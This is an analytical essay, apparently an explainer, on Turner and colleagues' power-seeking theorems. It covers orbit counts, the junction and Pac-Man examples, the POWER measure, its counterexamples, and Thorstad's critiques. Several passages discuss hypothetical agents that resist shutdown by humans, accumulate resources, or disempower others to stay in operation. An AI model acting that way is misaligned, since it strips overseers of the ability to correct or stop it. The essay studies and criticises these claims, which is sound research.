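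Step 5 gives a stronger result than is required for the vote count. If D makes left optimal with probability 0.95, then its partner φD makes right optimal with probability at least 0.95. If an observer's beliefs D treat the two branches alike, so that φD and D are the same, then right is at least as likely to be optimal as left under D itself, and no vote count is needed. This holds however the rewards depend on one another, even if the terminal state's reward has a different distribution from the rest.

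### How weak "most" can be

The orbit of a reward of 1 on a single state has eight members, one for each state that can hold the reward. At any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, only right is optimal in the three members that put the reward at the right entrance or in one of the two rooms beyond it. Only left is optimal in the three that put it on the left branch. Another member puts it on the terminal state. In the last, the reward is at the junction, where the agent collects it before choosing, so all three exits tie. Right and left are each the only optimal action in three members, which satisfies the proposition.

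In other orbits, more members favor right than left. The table compares only right and left, so a member counts as a tie if it makes the terminal exit the only optimal choice. The last row applies for γ near 1, and the other rows hold for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

| Rewards | Orbit size | Favour right | Favour left | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same on every state | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
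| 1 on one state, 0 elsewhere | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 on one state, 1 elsewhere | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 on two states, 1 elsewhere | 28 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| IID and uniform on [0, 1] | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| independent, uniform on [1, 2] for one state and on [0, 1] elsewhere | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

When rewards of 1 are common and 0 is rare, going right does better. If one of the two rooms on the right has reward 0, the agent can choose the other, but on the left it cannot avoid the lower room.

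The proposition also covers the converse, that left is at least as likely to be optimal as right for most distributions. If the two branches were mirror images, both claims would be true, and every orbit would divide evenly. The converse fails if some course that begins with a is the single best course for some reward function and has no twin among the courses that begin with b. Two courses on the right have no twin on the left. One of them, going to the lower right room and then staying in the upper right one, is never the single best, because an agent that prefers the upper room should go there at once, and an agent that prefers the lower room should not leave it. The other, going straight to the upper right room and staying there, is the single best course when only that room has a reward, so the converse fails at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

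A single orbit is enough to refute a claim about all orbits. Turner and colleagues use orbits of IID reward distributions, each of which has only one member. Right is strictly more likely to be optimal than left under any continuous, bounded IID distribution, so the converse fails. This does not show that right is more likely to be optimal in most members of every orbit, as the three-three split demonstrates, or that right is optimal for at least half of reward functions, since its share in the baseline was only 47 per cent.

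### Why the comparisons do not add up to a ranking

The proposition compares two actions at a time. Suppose most distributions put right above left, and most put left above the terminal state. These may not be the same distributions, so it doesn't follow that most rank the exits in the order right, left, terminal. If six out of ten distributions put right above left, and six out of ten put left above the terminal state, as few as two may do both. Turner and colleagues give this warning in a footnote about POWER, and the same arithmetic applies to optimality probabilities.

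*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* states that, for every discount rate below 1, right is at least as likely to be optimal as left, and left at least as likely as shutdown, each for most distributions. The first comparison is correct, but the second does not follow from the proposition. An agent that shuts down spends every later step in the terminal state, while an agent that goes left always passes through the entrance first. Relabelling states cannot turn a visit count concentrated on one state into a count spread over two. A copy exists once the agent is in the lower left room, where it can stay, but by then it has left the junction.

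The second link is false for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample is the orbit of reward functions that give 0 to one state and 1 to all the others. If the 0 is at the left entrance or in the lower left room, going left loses some reward and the terminal exit loses none, so the terminal exit is better than left for these two members of the orbit. Left is better for only one member, which has the 0 on the terminal state.

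Even going right can do worse than taking the terminal exit. Consider the 28 reward functions that assign 0 to two states and 1 to the others. Going right yields less than full reward when one of the zeros is at the right entrance or when both are in the right-hand rooms. The terminal exit yields less than full reward only when one of the zeros is on the terminal state. The terminal exit is therefore better than right under seven of these reward functions and worse under six. A branch with many states offers more places to settle, but the agent has to pass through some of them first. At these discount rates, a low reward at the entrance can outweigh the benefit of having more options after it.

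### Some reward functions are likelier than others

Counting votes gives every member of an orbit the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is a choice, and that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. In their discussion, they write that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to make the option-preserving action optimal in the situations their theorems cover. They add that there is prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to specify the members of an orbit that do not reward "bad power-seeking".

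Suppose an observer believes that an agent's designers placed a reward of 1 on the lower left room with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the upper right room. Left then has an optimality probability of 0.9. The orbit of this distribution, D, has 56 members, one for each ordered choice of a likely and an unlikely state. The other 55 describe beliefs that the observer does not hold. Someone who knows D can calculate the optimality probabilities directly, and counting how many rearrangements of D favor each action adds nothing to the result.

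The vote is informative for an observer who knows which reward values an agent has but not which states carry them. The proposition shows that no list of values gives left a majority over right across its arrangements, so there is no safe kind of reward function that mostly favours left. This is stronger than the corresponding statement about a uniform distribution over reward functions, which would allow left to have a majority in some orbits as long as right had large enough majorities in others.

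Whether this makes good reward functions hard to specify depends on the mistakes designers make. A random rearrangement is one model of a mistake, and the exchange in the proof moves the whole reward from one branch to the other. A designer may well make a much smaller mistake, such as rewarding the upper left room instead of the lower left one, and left would still be optimal.

Many members of an orbit would also be strange goals. Turner and colleagues suggest that the proposition applies to a robot moving through a room with a vase. A robot that leaves the vase intact can do everything it could do if the vase were broken, and it can still break the vase later, so optimal policies should tend not to break it immediately. A critic objected that a robot with no interest in the vase has no reason to avoid breaking it. Turner replied that he was claiming only that most agents do not break the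 vase at the first opportunity, not that most never break it.

If a reward function depends only on the robot's position, breaking the vase and sparing it are equally good, provided that the robot moves equally well either way. But most reward functions in its orbit do depend on the vase, because a permutation reassigns rewards without regard to position. One might reward standing at the door when the vase is broken and at the window when it is intact. Turner listed this among the limits of the theory. Engineers often build a reward function from features such as position or speed, and most of its permutations may be impossible to express in those features.

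### Simple programs and hidden mines

Instead of weighting reward functions equally or by a designer's intentions, one could suppose that simple ones are likelier than complicated ones, and perhaps the simple ones mostly favour left. Turner answered this with an analogy to Minesweeper, where the player uncovers squares on a grid and loses by uncovering a mine. Suppose that for every square, that square or its mirror image across the diagonal (or both) contains a mine. Someone might hope that any reasonably simple way of choosing a square would be safe, and that only a contrived program would hit a mine.

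If a program outputs the coordinates of a safe square, a second program can run it, swap the two coordinates and output the coordinates of a mine. The second program is only a few bits longer and takes hardly any more time to run. So no safe way of choosing a square is much simpler or faster than every unsafe way.

The argument for reward functions has the same form. A simplicity prior gives each reward function a probability that falls by roughly half for every additional bit in the shortest program that computes it. Start with a program for a reward function that makes only left optimal. Adding code for the exchange φ produces a program for one that makes only right optimal. If the addition takes k bits, then

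P(only right is optimal) ≥ 2^(−k) · P(only left is optimal).

φ never maps two reward functions to the same one, so their contributions can be added without double counting. The exchange at the junction has a short description because it consists of three swaps, but the guarantee still shrinks quickly as k grows. If k is 10 bits and left-only reward functions have a total probability of 0.6, the bound gives right-only ones a probability of at least 0.0006. If k is 15 bits, the factor is about 1 in 33,000.

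Turner considered the bound very loose. It counts only the right-only reward functions that come from a left-only one through a single exchange, although other permutations may also work and some right-only reward functions have short programs themselves. He did not claim that right must be at least as probable as left under a simplicity prior, because some programming languages may make the left-only reward functions especially short. He also withdrew an early version of the result in which k did not depend on the environment. A program that searches for a suitable permutation needs a description of the environment, and the length of that description adds to k. The guarantee is therefore weaker in complicated environments, which matter most for the argument about AI.

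The mine example refutes the hope that danger requires complexity, but it doesn't show that a simple program is likely to hit a mine. Whenever the mirror image of a mined square is safe, exchanging the coordinates turns an unsafe program into a safe one and adds the same small amount of complexity. At the junction, the exchange moves a reward of 1 from the upper right room to the upper left room, which changes the optimal exit from right to left. Simplicity alone therefore can't separate two reward functions that differ by a short exchange.

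The analogy also exaggerates the danger at the junction. On the grid, every mirrored pair of squares contains at least one mine, so for any random method of choosing squares, either the method or its mirror image hits a mine at least half the time. The exchange at the junction doesn't guarantee that right is optimal at least half the time, either before or after it, because a reward function that makes only the terminal exit optimal still makes only that exit optimal after the exchange.

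Turner himself wrote that people are probably far more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* goes further and questions whether permuted values reveal much about an agent that acts on its own. A designer who can inspect a reward function before using it knows more than a Minesweeper player making the first move, who has no information about where the mines are. The theorem does not estimate how often such an inspection would catch a reward function that favors the wrong turn.

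## Staying alive in Pac-Man: comparing sets of long-run outcomes

The proposition that ranked going right above going left at the junction requires visit counts to match exactly, which is rare in larger environments. It also could not rank going left above the terminal exit, because an agent that goes left must first pass through an entrance where the reward may be low. Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by looking only at where an agent ends up. Their main example is Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase them.

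Turner and colleagues keep Pac-Man's rules but drop its score, so a reward function can assign any number to any screen. In their example, a ghost is just to the agent's left. Going left kills the agent immediately and leads to a "game over" terminal state. *MDPs are not subjective* specifies that this state shows the final configuration of the maze, so dying in another corner leads to a different terminal state. The agent can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes by going in other directions. They conclude that average-optimal policies tend not to go left, even though most reward functions look nothing like the usual score.

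### Shares of time in the long run

A recurrent state distribution lists the share of time that an agent spends in each state over an unlimited future. To find it, take a policy's visit distribution f, multiply it by 1−γ so that the entries sum to 1, and let γ approach 1:

d = lim (1−γ) · f(γ), as γ → 1.

For example, an agent that leaves the junction for the lower left room and stays there has discounted counts of 1 for the junction, γ for the entrance and γ²/(1−γ) for the room. Multiplying by 1−γ gives 1−γ, γ(1−γ) and γ². These approach 0, 0 and 1 as γ approaches 1, so states that the agent only passes through contribute nothing in the limit.

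Each recurrent state distribution is one possible long-run outcome, and the junction has six. The agent can stay forever in the terminal state, the lower left room or either right-hand room, or it can split its time equally between the two left-hand rooms or the two right-hand rooms. Splitting time on the right is dominated, since staying in the better room is always at least as good.

The long-run average reward of an outcome is d · r, the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the share of time spent in that state. A policy is average-optimal if, from every state, it leads to an outcome with the highest average reward available from there. The average optimality probability of a set of outcomes is the probability that, for a randomly drawn reward function, some average-optimal policy leads to an outcome in the set.

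Average optimality is a looser standard than optimality in the limit as γ approaches 1. If only the right entrance has a reward, every exit gives a long-run average of 0, so all three are average-optimal. A discounting agent should still go right to collect the reward once. Under a continuous distribution over reward functions, different outcomes have equal averages with probability zero, so an optimal agent ends up in the same place under both standards. The optimal next actions can still differ if several routes lead to the same outcome.

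### Theorem 6.13

The theorem compares two sets of outcomes, D and D′, that are available from the same state:

Suppose D contains a copy of D′, and no outcome in either set shares a state with an undominated outcome outside both sets. Then, for most distributions over reward functions, average-optimal policies are at least as likely to end up in D as in D′.

A copy now only has to match the long-run shares of time, and "most" again refers to a count within every orbit. The converse fails if D contains an undominated outcome outside the copy.

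The proof exchanges rewards between the states in D and D′, as the junction proof exchanged them between left and right. The condition on shared states keeps this exchange from changing the average of any undominated outside outcome. Without that condition, moving a high reward from D′ to D might also raise an outside outcome's average enough to make it the best outcome.

At the junction, let D′ contain only the terminal outcome, and let D contain the two outcomes on the left. Swapping the terminal state with the lower left room turns the terminal outcome into the outcome of staying in that room. The right-hand outcomes involve neither the terminal state nor the left-hand rooms, so the theorem applies. For most distributions, an average-optimal agent is at least as likely to end up on the left as in the terminal state.

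Ignoring the entrances changes the vote considerably. Each entry in the table gives the number of arrangements in which the first exit is optimal and the second is not, followed by the number in which the second is optimal and the first is not:

| Rewards | Comparison | For γ strictly between 0 and 1 | For average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on one state, 1 elsewhere | left against terminal | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1 |
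| 0 on two states, 1 elsewhere | right against terminal | 6 to 7 | 7 to 1 |

In the second row, when the zeros are on the terminal state and the right entrance, the case counts for neither the terminal exit nor right under discounting, because left is better than both. With average reward, the same case counts for right. The terminal exit gives a higher average than right only when both right-hand rooms have reward 0.

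### Corollary 6.14 and the ghost

The corollary concerns states where an agent can remain forever:

Suppose an agent can reach each of two states with certainty and stay there forever, and let x be one of them. For most distributions over reward functions, average-optimal policies are at least as likely to end up in some outcome other than staying in x as to end up staying in x.

The converse fails if there is a third such state. The condition on shared states holds because D′ contains only the outcome of staying in x and D contains every other outcome.

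If a reward function makes staying in x the only average-optimal outcome, it gives x a higher reward than the other state, y. If those two rewards are swapped, staying in y gives a higher average than staying in x, so staying in x is no longer optimal. As at the junction, each reward function that favours x therefore has its own partner that favours something else.

In Pac-Man, let x be the game-over screen that follows from going left. The other moves lead to many other final screens, none of which the agent can reach after going left. Average-optimal policies tend to end up in an outcome other than x, so they tend not to go left.

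This result concerns avoiding one particular death. Many of the other outcomes are also game-over screens, and a reward function may make it best to die a little further on. The corollary also doesn't distinguish losing from winning. If completing the game led to a single victory screen, average-optimal policies would tend to avoid that screen too, provided the agent could instead settle with certainty in some other state.

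With IID continuous rewards and 1,000 other final screens that the agent can reach with certainty, going left is average-optimal for at most one reward function in 1,001. For an arbitrary orbit, however, the corollary guarantees only that no more members of the orbit favor x than favor the alternatives, whether there is one alternative or a thousand.

### Ending up somewhere and passing through

If the agent can leave a state, the corollary covers only whether it stays there. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the centre of a room. Average-optimal robots tend not to idle there forever, but they may often cross that spot on the way elsewhere. The corollary implies a tendency not to enter a state only if the state is terminal, because an agent that enters a terminal state stays there.

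The corollary also does not determine how close the agent will get to a terminal state. For example, a car might be on a one-way street with five places in a row, the last of which is a scrapyard. At each of the first four places, the car can stay or drive on to the next. With IID continuous rewards, driving on is average-optimal for four fifths of reward functions at the first place, three quarters at the second and two thirds at the third. But a car that starts at the first place and follows an average-optimal policy ends in the scrapyard for only one fifth of reward functions.

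Turner and colleagues compare two actions at a fork where the actions lead to disjoint sets of outcomes. If the first action's set contains a copy of the second's, the first action tends to be average-optimal over the second, and it tends to lead to more POWER at γ = 1. They expect such forks to be fairly common where actions are irreversible.

When the sets overlap, average reward can give a misleading ranking. In the earlier student example, trade school leaves all three careers open, while college leads to only two. A student who cares only about long-run average reward loses nothing through delay, so starting with trade school is average-optimal for every student, while starting with college is average-optimal for only two thirds. When later rewards count for less, the ranking reverses. Turner and colleagues leave to future work the general connection between average optimality and optimality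 at discount rates near 1.

The theorem's conditions are easiest to meet in environments with repeated parts. Suppose a robot moves without error among three similar rooms and can idle anywhere. A longer route is never better than idling at the best place along it, so every undominated outcome belongs to one room. Relabelling the rooms turns the outcomes in one into the outcomes in another. The theorem then implies that, for most distributions, the robot is at least as likely to end up in one of the first two rooms as in the third.

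### A ghost that moves at random

Randomness can remove these copies. A critic of the paper pointed out that the corollary does not apply to a version of Pac-Man in which at least one ghost always moves at random. The final screen includes the ghosts' positions, so no policy can guarantee a particular final screen unless death is immediate. Going left puts all the probability on one state, while every other policy spreads it over several. A permutation can move these probabilities to different states but cannot combine them.

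A small example shows that the conclusion can be false when the proof fails. From the starting state, going left always leads to the same final screen. Going up leads to one of two other final screens with equal probability, and going right does the same with two more. The agent stays on whichever screen it reaches.

If rewards are independent and uniform on [0, 1], going left to certain death is average-optimal with probability 23/60, or about 38 per cent. If the agent could choose freely among the five screens, that probability would be 20 per cent. Avoiding certain death is still more likely to be optimal, but by a smaller margin, because the agent can choose only between two gambles over the other four screens.

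For other rewards, going left to certain death is optimal more often than gambling. The rewards 20, 19, 17, 13, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the starting state and the five screens, one to each, in 720 ways. Going left is the only average-optimal move in 384 of these, and one of the gambles is better in the other 336. This is because a gamble needs two good rewards to do really well, whereas going left needs only one. Without the randomness, left would be best in only 144 arrangements.

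Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the theorem's similarity condition hard to satisfy, and they hope for results about sets of outcomes that are almost similar. Such results need not conflict with this example, because the mismatch here is large. But they would require a way to measure how much randomness there can be before a comparison no longer holds.

### From avoiding shutdown to gathering resources

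Models of a task often represent shutdown as a terminal state. If the agent can reach another lasting outcome, the corollary applies to shutdown as it does to the ghost. Turner and colleagues imagine a real agent that maximises average reward and begins to misbehave while its designers still control it. They expect such agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them if physically able to. They also conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents in the environment.

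An early version of the paper presented resource acquisition as something its theorems established. It is more accurate to call it a conjecture, since the model doesn't separately represent resources or other agents. Deriving the claim from Theorem 6.13 would require showing that the outcomes available with a resource contain a copy of those available without it. The decision whether to take the resource would also have to be a fork. That decision may be irreversible if a rival will take the resource unless the agent takes it now. But if the agent can come back for it later, both actions leave many of the same outcomes open, and the argument for a fork does not apply.

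Showing that an agent would harm others requires a further argument, because the agent can gain options without taking them from anyone. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents.

Thorstad criticised the use of power-seeking theorems in arguments about existential risk in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he accepts the step from the corollary to shutdown avoidance for the sake of argument, but objects to what follows as "premise shifting". The argument for catastrophe needs the premise that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain values far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. He reads the theorems as support for a different premise, that an agent already pursuing such a catastrophic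 goal would resist shutdown. That premise is a reply to the suggestion that people could simply switch a dangerous system off, but it is no reason to think that the system would pursue a catastrophic goal.

Thorstad considers two ways to connect the premises. One is to argue that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as many resources as it can, both to widen its choices and to stop people from narrowing them. He replies that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Even an agent that values its options need not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. For example, people find money useful for many purposes, but most would not rob a bank for it, because they also care about other people and the law.

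The other way to infer disempowerment is to argue from POWER itself, which measures how well placed an agent is to achieve goals in general. This inference requires knowing what the agent wants and what it would count as success, because its own goal may be harmless. Thorstad notes that the theorems are compatible with an agent that puts itself in the best position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

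The objection is correct about the gap, but Thorstad's version of the shutdown premise is narrower than the result. Corollary 6.14 covers all kinds of reward functions, including those with no catastrophic aim. If an agent could stay in operation only by controlling everyone who might switch it off, it could have a reason to seek that control even if its goal were harmless. Thorstad grants that the argument would work if agents believed they had to disempower humanity fully to prevent shutdown. The disagreement is therefore largely about what an agent would have to do to stay in operation, and in the Pac-Man example it only has to step in another direction.

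An average-optimal agent will accept any finite period of low reward to reach a better permanent outcome, because temporary losses have no weight in a long-run average. This makes it more single-minded than the people in Thorstad's bank example. Permanent harm to people still counts against an outcome if the reward function gives their welfare enough weight. Whether an agent would accept such harm depends on its reward function, which a vote over permutations does not determine.

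Turner and colleagues state that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". Most real tasks are only partly observable, and trained systems rarely find the exactly optimal policies that the theorems assume. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalise, partly because researchers aim to bring learned policies closer to optimal, but they leave the proof to future work.

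## Two environments where the action that keeps more options is less often optimal

Turner and colleagues found small environments where the action that leads to more POWER is less often optimal than its alternative. This differs from the results about the junction and about irreversible forks, where the favoured action tends both to be optimal and to lead to more POWER. Those results make it look as if the action tends to be optimal because it leads to more POWER, since being able to achieve goals in general ought to help with most particular goals.

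### From average value to POWER

The average optimal value of a state is the discounted reward that an agent earns from there with the best policy for its goal, averaged over reward functions. POWER makes two corrections to it:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s under the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. The first correction subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent collects it whatever it does next. The second correction multiplies by (1−γ)/γ. The remaining rewards start one step ahead, and their weights add up to γ/(1−γ), so this factor turns their total into a weighted average. Otherwise, the figure would grow without bound as γ approaches 1.

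If a state offers an immediate choice between two terminal states and rewards are IID uniform on [0, 1], the state's average optimal value is 6.5 at γ = 0.9 and 66.5 at γ = 0.99. POWER subtracts the expected reward of the current state, 1/2, and rescales the result. It equals 2/3 in both cases, which is the mean of the better of two rewards.

POWER can still depend on γ. Turner and colleagues compare that state, which offers two options immediately, with one where the agent must wait a step and then choose among three terminal states. The second state's POWER is (1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4, which exceeds the first state's 2/3 only when γ is above 2/3.

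With IID rewards, POWER is lowest where the agent has no choices, and it equals the mean reward there. An action "seeks" more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the next state is higher. At γ = 1, no action can be expected to increase POWER. The agent can only keep its long-run options or give some up, even though the word "seeks" suggests that it builds up power.

Optimality probability measures how often an action is best, while POWER averages how well the agent can do afterwards. The difference is like that between a median and a mean. With two actions and no ties, one action is more often optimal if the median of its advantage over the other, across goals, is above zero. If rewards are also IID, it leads to more POWER if the mean of that advantage is above zero. A few large gains can outweigh many small losses in a mean but not in a median.

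An agent that does not yet know its goal should compare states by their mean optimal value. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent that receives tasks from a known distribution, with enough time between tasks to reach any state. It should use that time to move to the state with the highest mean optimal value. Once it has a task, it should do whatever is best for that task. TurnTrout similarly agrees, in a reply to a commenter, that gaining power is a good heuristic for agents that can plan only a few steps ahead. Such an agent may be very patient and still unable to see which distant outcome it will want.

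POWER also assumes that the agent can find the optimal policy for any goal. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows. Their example has five terminal states, two of which can be reached only through single actions hidden among an astronomical number of others. At γ = 1 with uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random averages 1/2, one that can find three terminal states averages 3/4, and one that can find all five averages 5/6. Learning raises this variant of POWER even though the environment stays the same.

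*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses its own definition, which is conceptually close to this one. A definition that counted reachable states would be simpler, but it would treat a state that the agent can only pass through the same as one where it can stay.

### North or north-east

The first counterexample is Figure 10 of the 2021 paper. From state 1, the agent can go north (N) or north-east (NE):

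- N leads to state 2, where the agent can stay forever or move on to state 3.
- NE leads straight to state 3, and from there the agent must go to one of two terminal states, 4 or 5.

TurnTrout credits Rohin Shah with the story of the student and the trade school, which illustrates this structure. In the story, trade school corresponds to going N and college to going NE.

Suppose the rewards are IID and uniform on [0, 1]. At γ = 1, an agent in state 2 can settle in any of three places, so its POWER is the expected value of the largest of three rewards, 3/4. An agent in state 3 can settle in only two, so its POWER is 2/3. State 1 also has a POWER of 3/4, so going N keeps the agent's POWER the same, while going NE reduces it to 2/3.

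To find the optimality probabilities, write M for the larger of R(4) and R(5). Leaving out R(1), which every course collects, the agent has three courses to compare:

- stay in state 2: γ/(1−γ) · R(2)
- go NE, then to the better terminal state: γ · R(3) + γ²/(1−γ) · M
- go N, on to state 3, then to the better terminal state: γ · R(2) + γ² · R(3) + γ³/(1−γ) · M

Let Y = (1−γ) · R(3) + γ · M. Staying in state 2 is at least as good as going NE exactly when R(2) ≥ Y. The detour is never the single best course, because it is worse than going NE by γ · (Y − R(2)) when R(2) is below Y, and worse than staying in state 2 when R(2) is above Y. So N is optimal exactly when R(2) ≥ Y. This is the same condition that made candy optimal in the earlier example, and its probability is again 1/2 − γ/6. As γ approaches 1, the probability that N is optimal falls to 1/3, and the probability that NE is optimal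 rises to 2/3.

The result at γ = 1 depends on defining optimality as a limit. Suppose the rewards are 0.5 for state 2, 0.2 for state 3, and 0.9 and 0.4 for the terminal states. At γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is 7.47 for going NE and 7.17 for the detour. As γ approaches 1, both totals grow without bound, but the gap between them approaches 0.4 because the detour replaces one step at 0.9 with one step at 0.5. Only NE is therefore optimal in the limit. The long-run average reward per step is 0.9 on both routes, so an agent maximizing only this average would be indifferent.

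The two measures give opposite rankings at every γ above 0. State 3 has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate. In state 2, the agent gets the larger of R(2) and Y. For a fixed value y of Y, the mean of this maximum is (1 + y²)/2. Since the mean of Y² is 1/3 + γ²/6, the POWER of state 2 is 2/3 + γ²/12. This is higher than 2/3 when γ is positive, but at every such γ, N is optimal for fewer than half of reward functions.

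The sizes of the gains and losses explain the disagreement. If R(2) is above Y, state 2's optimal value exceeds state 3's by (R(2) − Y)/(1−γ), because the agent receives the difference at every step. If R(2) is below Y, state 2's optimal value is lower by only Y − R(2), because the agent can leave after one step. At γ = 0.9, a given difference in favour of state 2 therefore counts ten times as much as the same difference against it. An agent should go N if it must choose before learning its goal and will learn it on arrival, but should usually go NE if it knows its goal from the start.

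At γ = 1, having the option to settle in state 2 raises the average reward per step only for the third of reward functions that give state 2 the highest reward of the three places to settle. The mean increase for those functions is 1/4, so the mean increase over all reward functions is 1/12, which is the gap between 3/4 and 2/3.

Turner proves in the 2022 thesis that an action can tend to seek more POWER without tending to be optimal, even when the tendency is judged across orbits of distributions instead of under a single distribution. Under any bounded distribution over reward functions, N leads to at least as much POWER as NE at γ = 1, because the agent can settle from state 2 anywhere it can settle from state 3. But NE is more likely to be optimal under an IID distribution, which is the only member of its orbit. Across the orbit of a single reward function that gives each of the five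 states a different reward, N is optimal at γ = 1 in 40 of the 120 arrangements and NE in the other 80.

### Is the result true by definition?

Turner uses the N and NE example to answer the suspicion that optimal policies "tautologically" tend to seek POWER. POWER is calculated from optimal value, and optimal policies maximise value, so the claim can sound like the claim that optimal policies tend to do well.

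The suspicion comes from confusing one goal with the average over all goals. An optimal policy maximises value for its own reward function. Nothing in the definition of POWER makes this policy move toward states that would also be good for other reward functions, and in the example most optimal policies do not. The example shows that more POWER does not by definition imply a higher optimality probability, so any theorem that connects the two needs conditions on the environment. Proposition 6.9 does not rank N above NE because an agent that goes N reaches the terminal states one step later, so the visit distributions available after N do not contain a copy of those available after NE.

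This objection is separate from the circularity that led TurnTrout to call an earlier theorem "a bit tautological". A counterexample to the general connection does not remove that circularity, but the later theorems avoid it by starting from the structure of the environment.

A weaker version of the charge still has some force. Turner and colleagues relabel states to prove that one action is at least as likely to be optimal as another. They then use the same relabelling in a separate argument to prove that the action leads to at least as much POWER. Neither result is used to prove the other, so removing POWER from the theory would not change its predictions about which actions tend to be optimal. The results about POWER describe what those actions have in common and support the word "power" in the paper's title, but they do not explain why agents choose those actions.

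### The glade and the oasis

The reversal in the first example happens because the two routes overlap. In the second example, the routes never meet. An agent at a crossroads can go up or right, and it cannot turn back. Going up leads to a glade, where it stays forever. Going right leads to an oasis and then a rock. From the rock, the agent can go to either the mountains or a house, where it stays.

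The glade offers no further choice, so its POWER is the mean reward. The oasis eventually gives the agent a choice between two places, so it has more POWER at every γ above 0, for IID rewards drawn from any continuous, bounded distribution. Turner and colleagues argue that the example does not depend on their definition, since under any reasonable notion of power, having a choice must give more power than having none.

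Going up is optimal when R(glade) is at least the normalised return of the other path:

X = (1−γ) · R(oasis) + γ(1−γ) · R(rock) + γ² · max(R(mountains), R(house))

The weights in X add up to 1, so with uniform rewards the glade is optimal with probability 1 minus the mean of X. The oasis and the rock each have a mean of 1/2, and the better of the last two places has a mean of 2/3. The probability is therefore 1/2 − γ²/6, which is below 1/2 for every γ above 0. This agrees with the ranking by POWER.

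Now draw each reward independently from the distribution with F(x) = x² on [0, 1], where F(x) is the probability that a reward is at most x. High rewards are common and low ones are rare. The mean is 2/3, and the median is about 0.71. A reward from this distribution is at least x with probability 1 − x², so

P(glade is optimal) = 1 − E[X²].

At γ = 0.12, X has a mean of about 0.669 and a variance of about 0.044. The mean of X² is the square of the mean plus the variance, or about 0.491, so the glade is optimal with probability 0.509. The oasis has more POWER, 0.683 compared with 0.667, but going there is optimal for slightly fewer reward functions.

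The late 2020 version of the paper by Turner and colleagues gives a much higher probability for this case, about 0.91, and Turner's post about the paper repeats it. That figure cannot be correct. The mean of X is at least 2/3, and the mean of a square is never less than the square of the mean, so the glade's probability is at most 1 − 4/9 = 5/9, or about 56 per cent. The 0.91 seems likely to be a misprint for 0.51, which differs by one digit. A stronger skew of the same form would not produce 0.91 either. For F(x) = x^k with k of at least 1, the same argument shows that the probability is always below 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent.

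The counterexample still holds after the correction, because it only requires a probability above 1/2. An appendix to the same version makes only the qualitative claim that going up is more often optimal and leads to less POWER. But the post is wrong that the vast majority of agents go up, since barely more than half do.

### Why averaging skewed rewards favours the glade

An agent in the glade receives one random reward forever. On the other path, it receives a weighted average of several. Under F(x) = x², a single reward is above its mean with probability 5/9, because occasional very low draws pull the mean below the median. Averaging offsets these low draws with higher ones and brings the return closer to the mean. If the other path always returned exactly 2/3, the glade would return more with probability 5/9. The glade's mean would still be 2/3, because its shortfalls would be larger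 on average than its gains.

The second path's final choice has the opposite effect, because it raises the mean of X. The balance between the two effects depends on γ. Working out the mean of X² for every discount rate gives

P(glade is optimal) = 1/2 + γ/9 − 13γ²/45 + γ³/9 − γ⁴/10.

For small γ, the term γ/9 dominates. It arises because moving some of the weight from the oasis to the rock lowers the variance of X. The benefit of choosing between the mountains and the house is weighted by γ², so it grows more slowly as γ rises from 0. With uniform rewards, only the mean of X affects the probability, so the reduction in variance has no effect.

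| γ | Glade optimal, uniform rewards | Glade optimal, F(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.12 | 49.8% | 50.9% |
| 0.21 | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| 0.5 | 45.8% | 49.1% |
| 0.9 | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| near 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The reversal occurs only when γ is below about 0.43. The glade's advantage peaks near γ = 0.21, where the glade is optimal for only 51.1 per cent of reward functions. Near γ = 1, the intermediate rewards no longer matter, and each of the three places to settle is equally likely to be the best. The N and NE example is a bigger problem for inferring behaviour from POWER, because the disagreement there grows with γ and does not require skewed rewards.

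Skew can also make the glade less likely to be optimal. In the mirror-image distribution, where low rewards are common and high ones rare, the glade is optimal at γ = 0.12 for only 48.6 per cent of reward functions. The map of states and moves is the same in each case, and the rewards are always IID. Turner and colleagues therefore prove that no criterion based on the map alone can always determine which of two actions is more likely to be optimal, even with IID rewards.

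## Shutdown as one state or as many: does the count depend on the description?

The glade and the oasis showed that the map of an environment doesn't always settle which action is more often optimal. Another objection concerns how someone draws the map. The trap in the textbook grid was rarely optimal because it was one state among eleven. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad asks what happens if shutdown is a large region instead of a single state.

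### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad replaces the terminal state behind the junction's third exit with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the left or on the right. The proposition by Turner and colleagues that ranked right above left then ranks Dreamland above both, at every discount rate.

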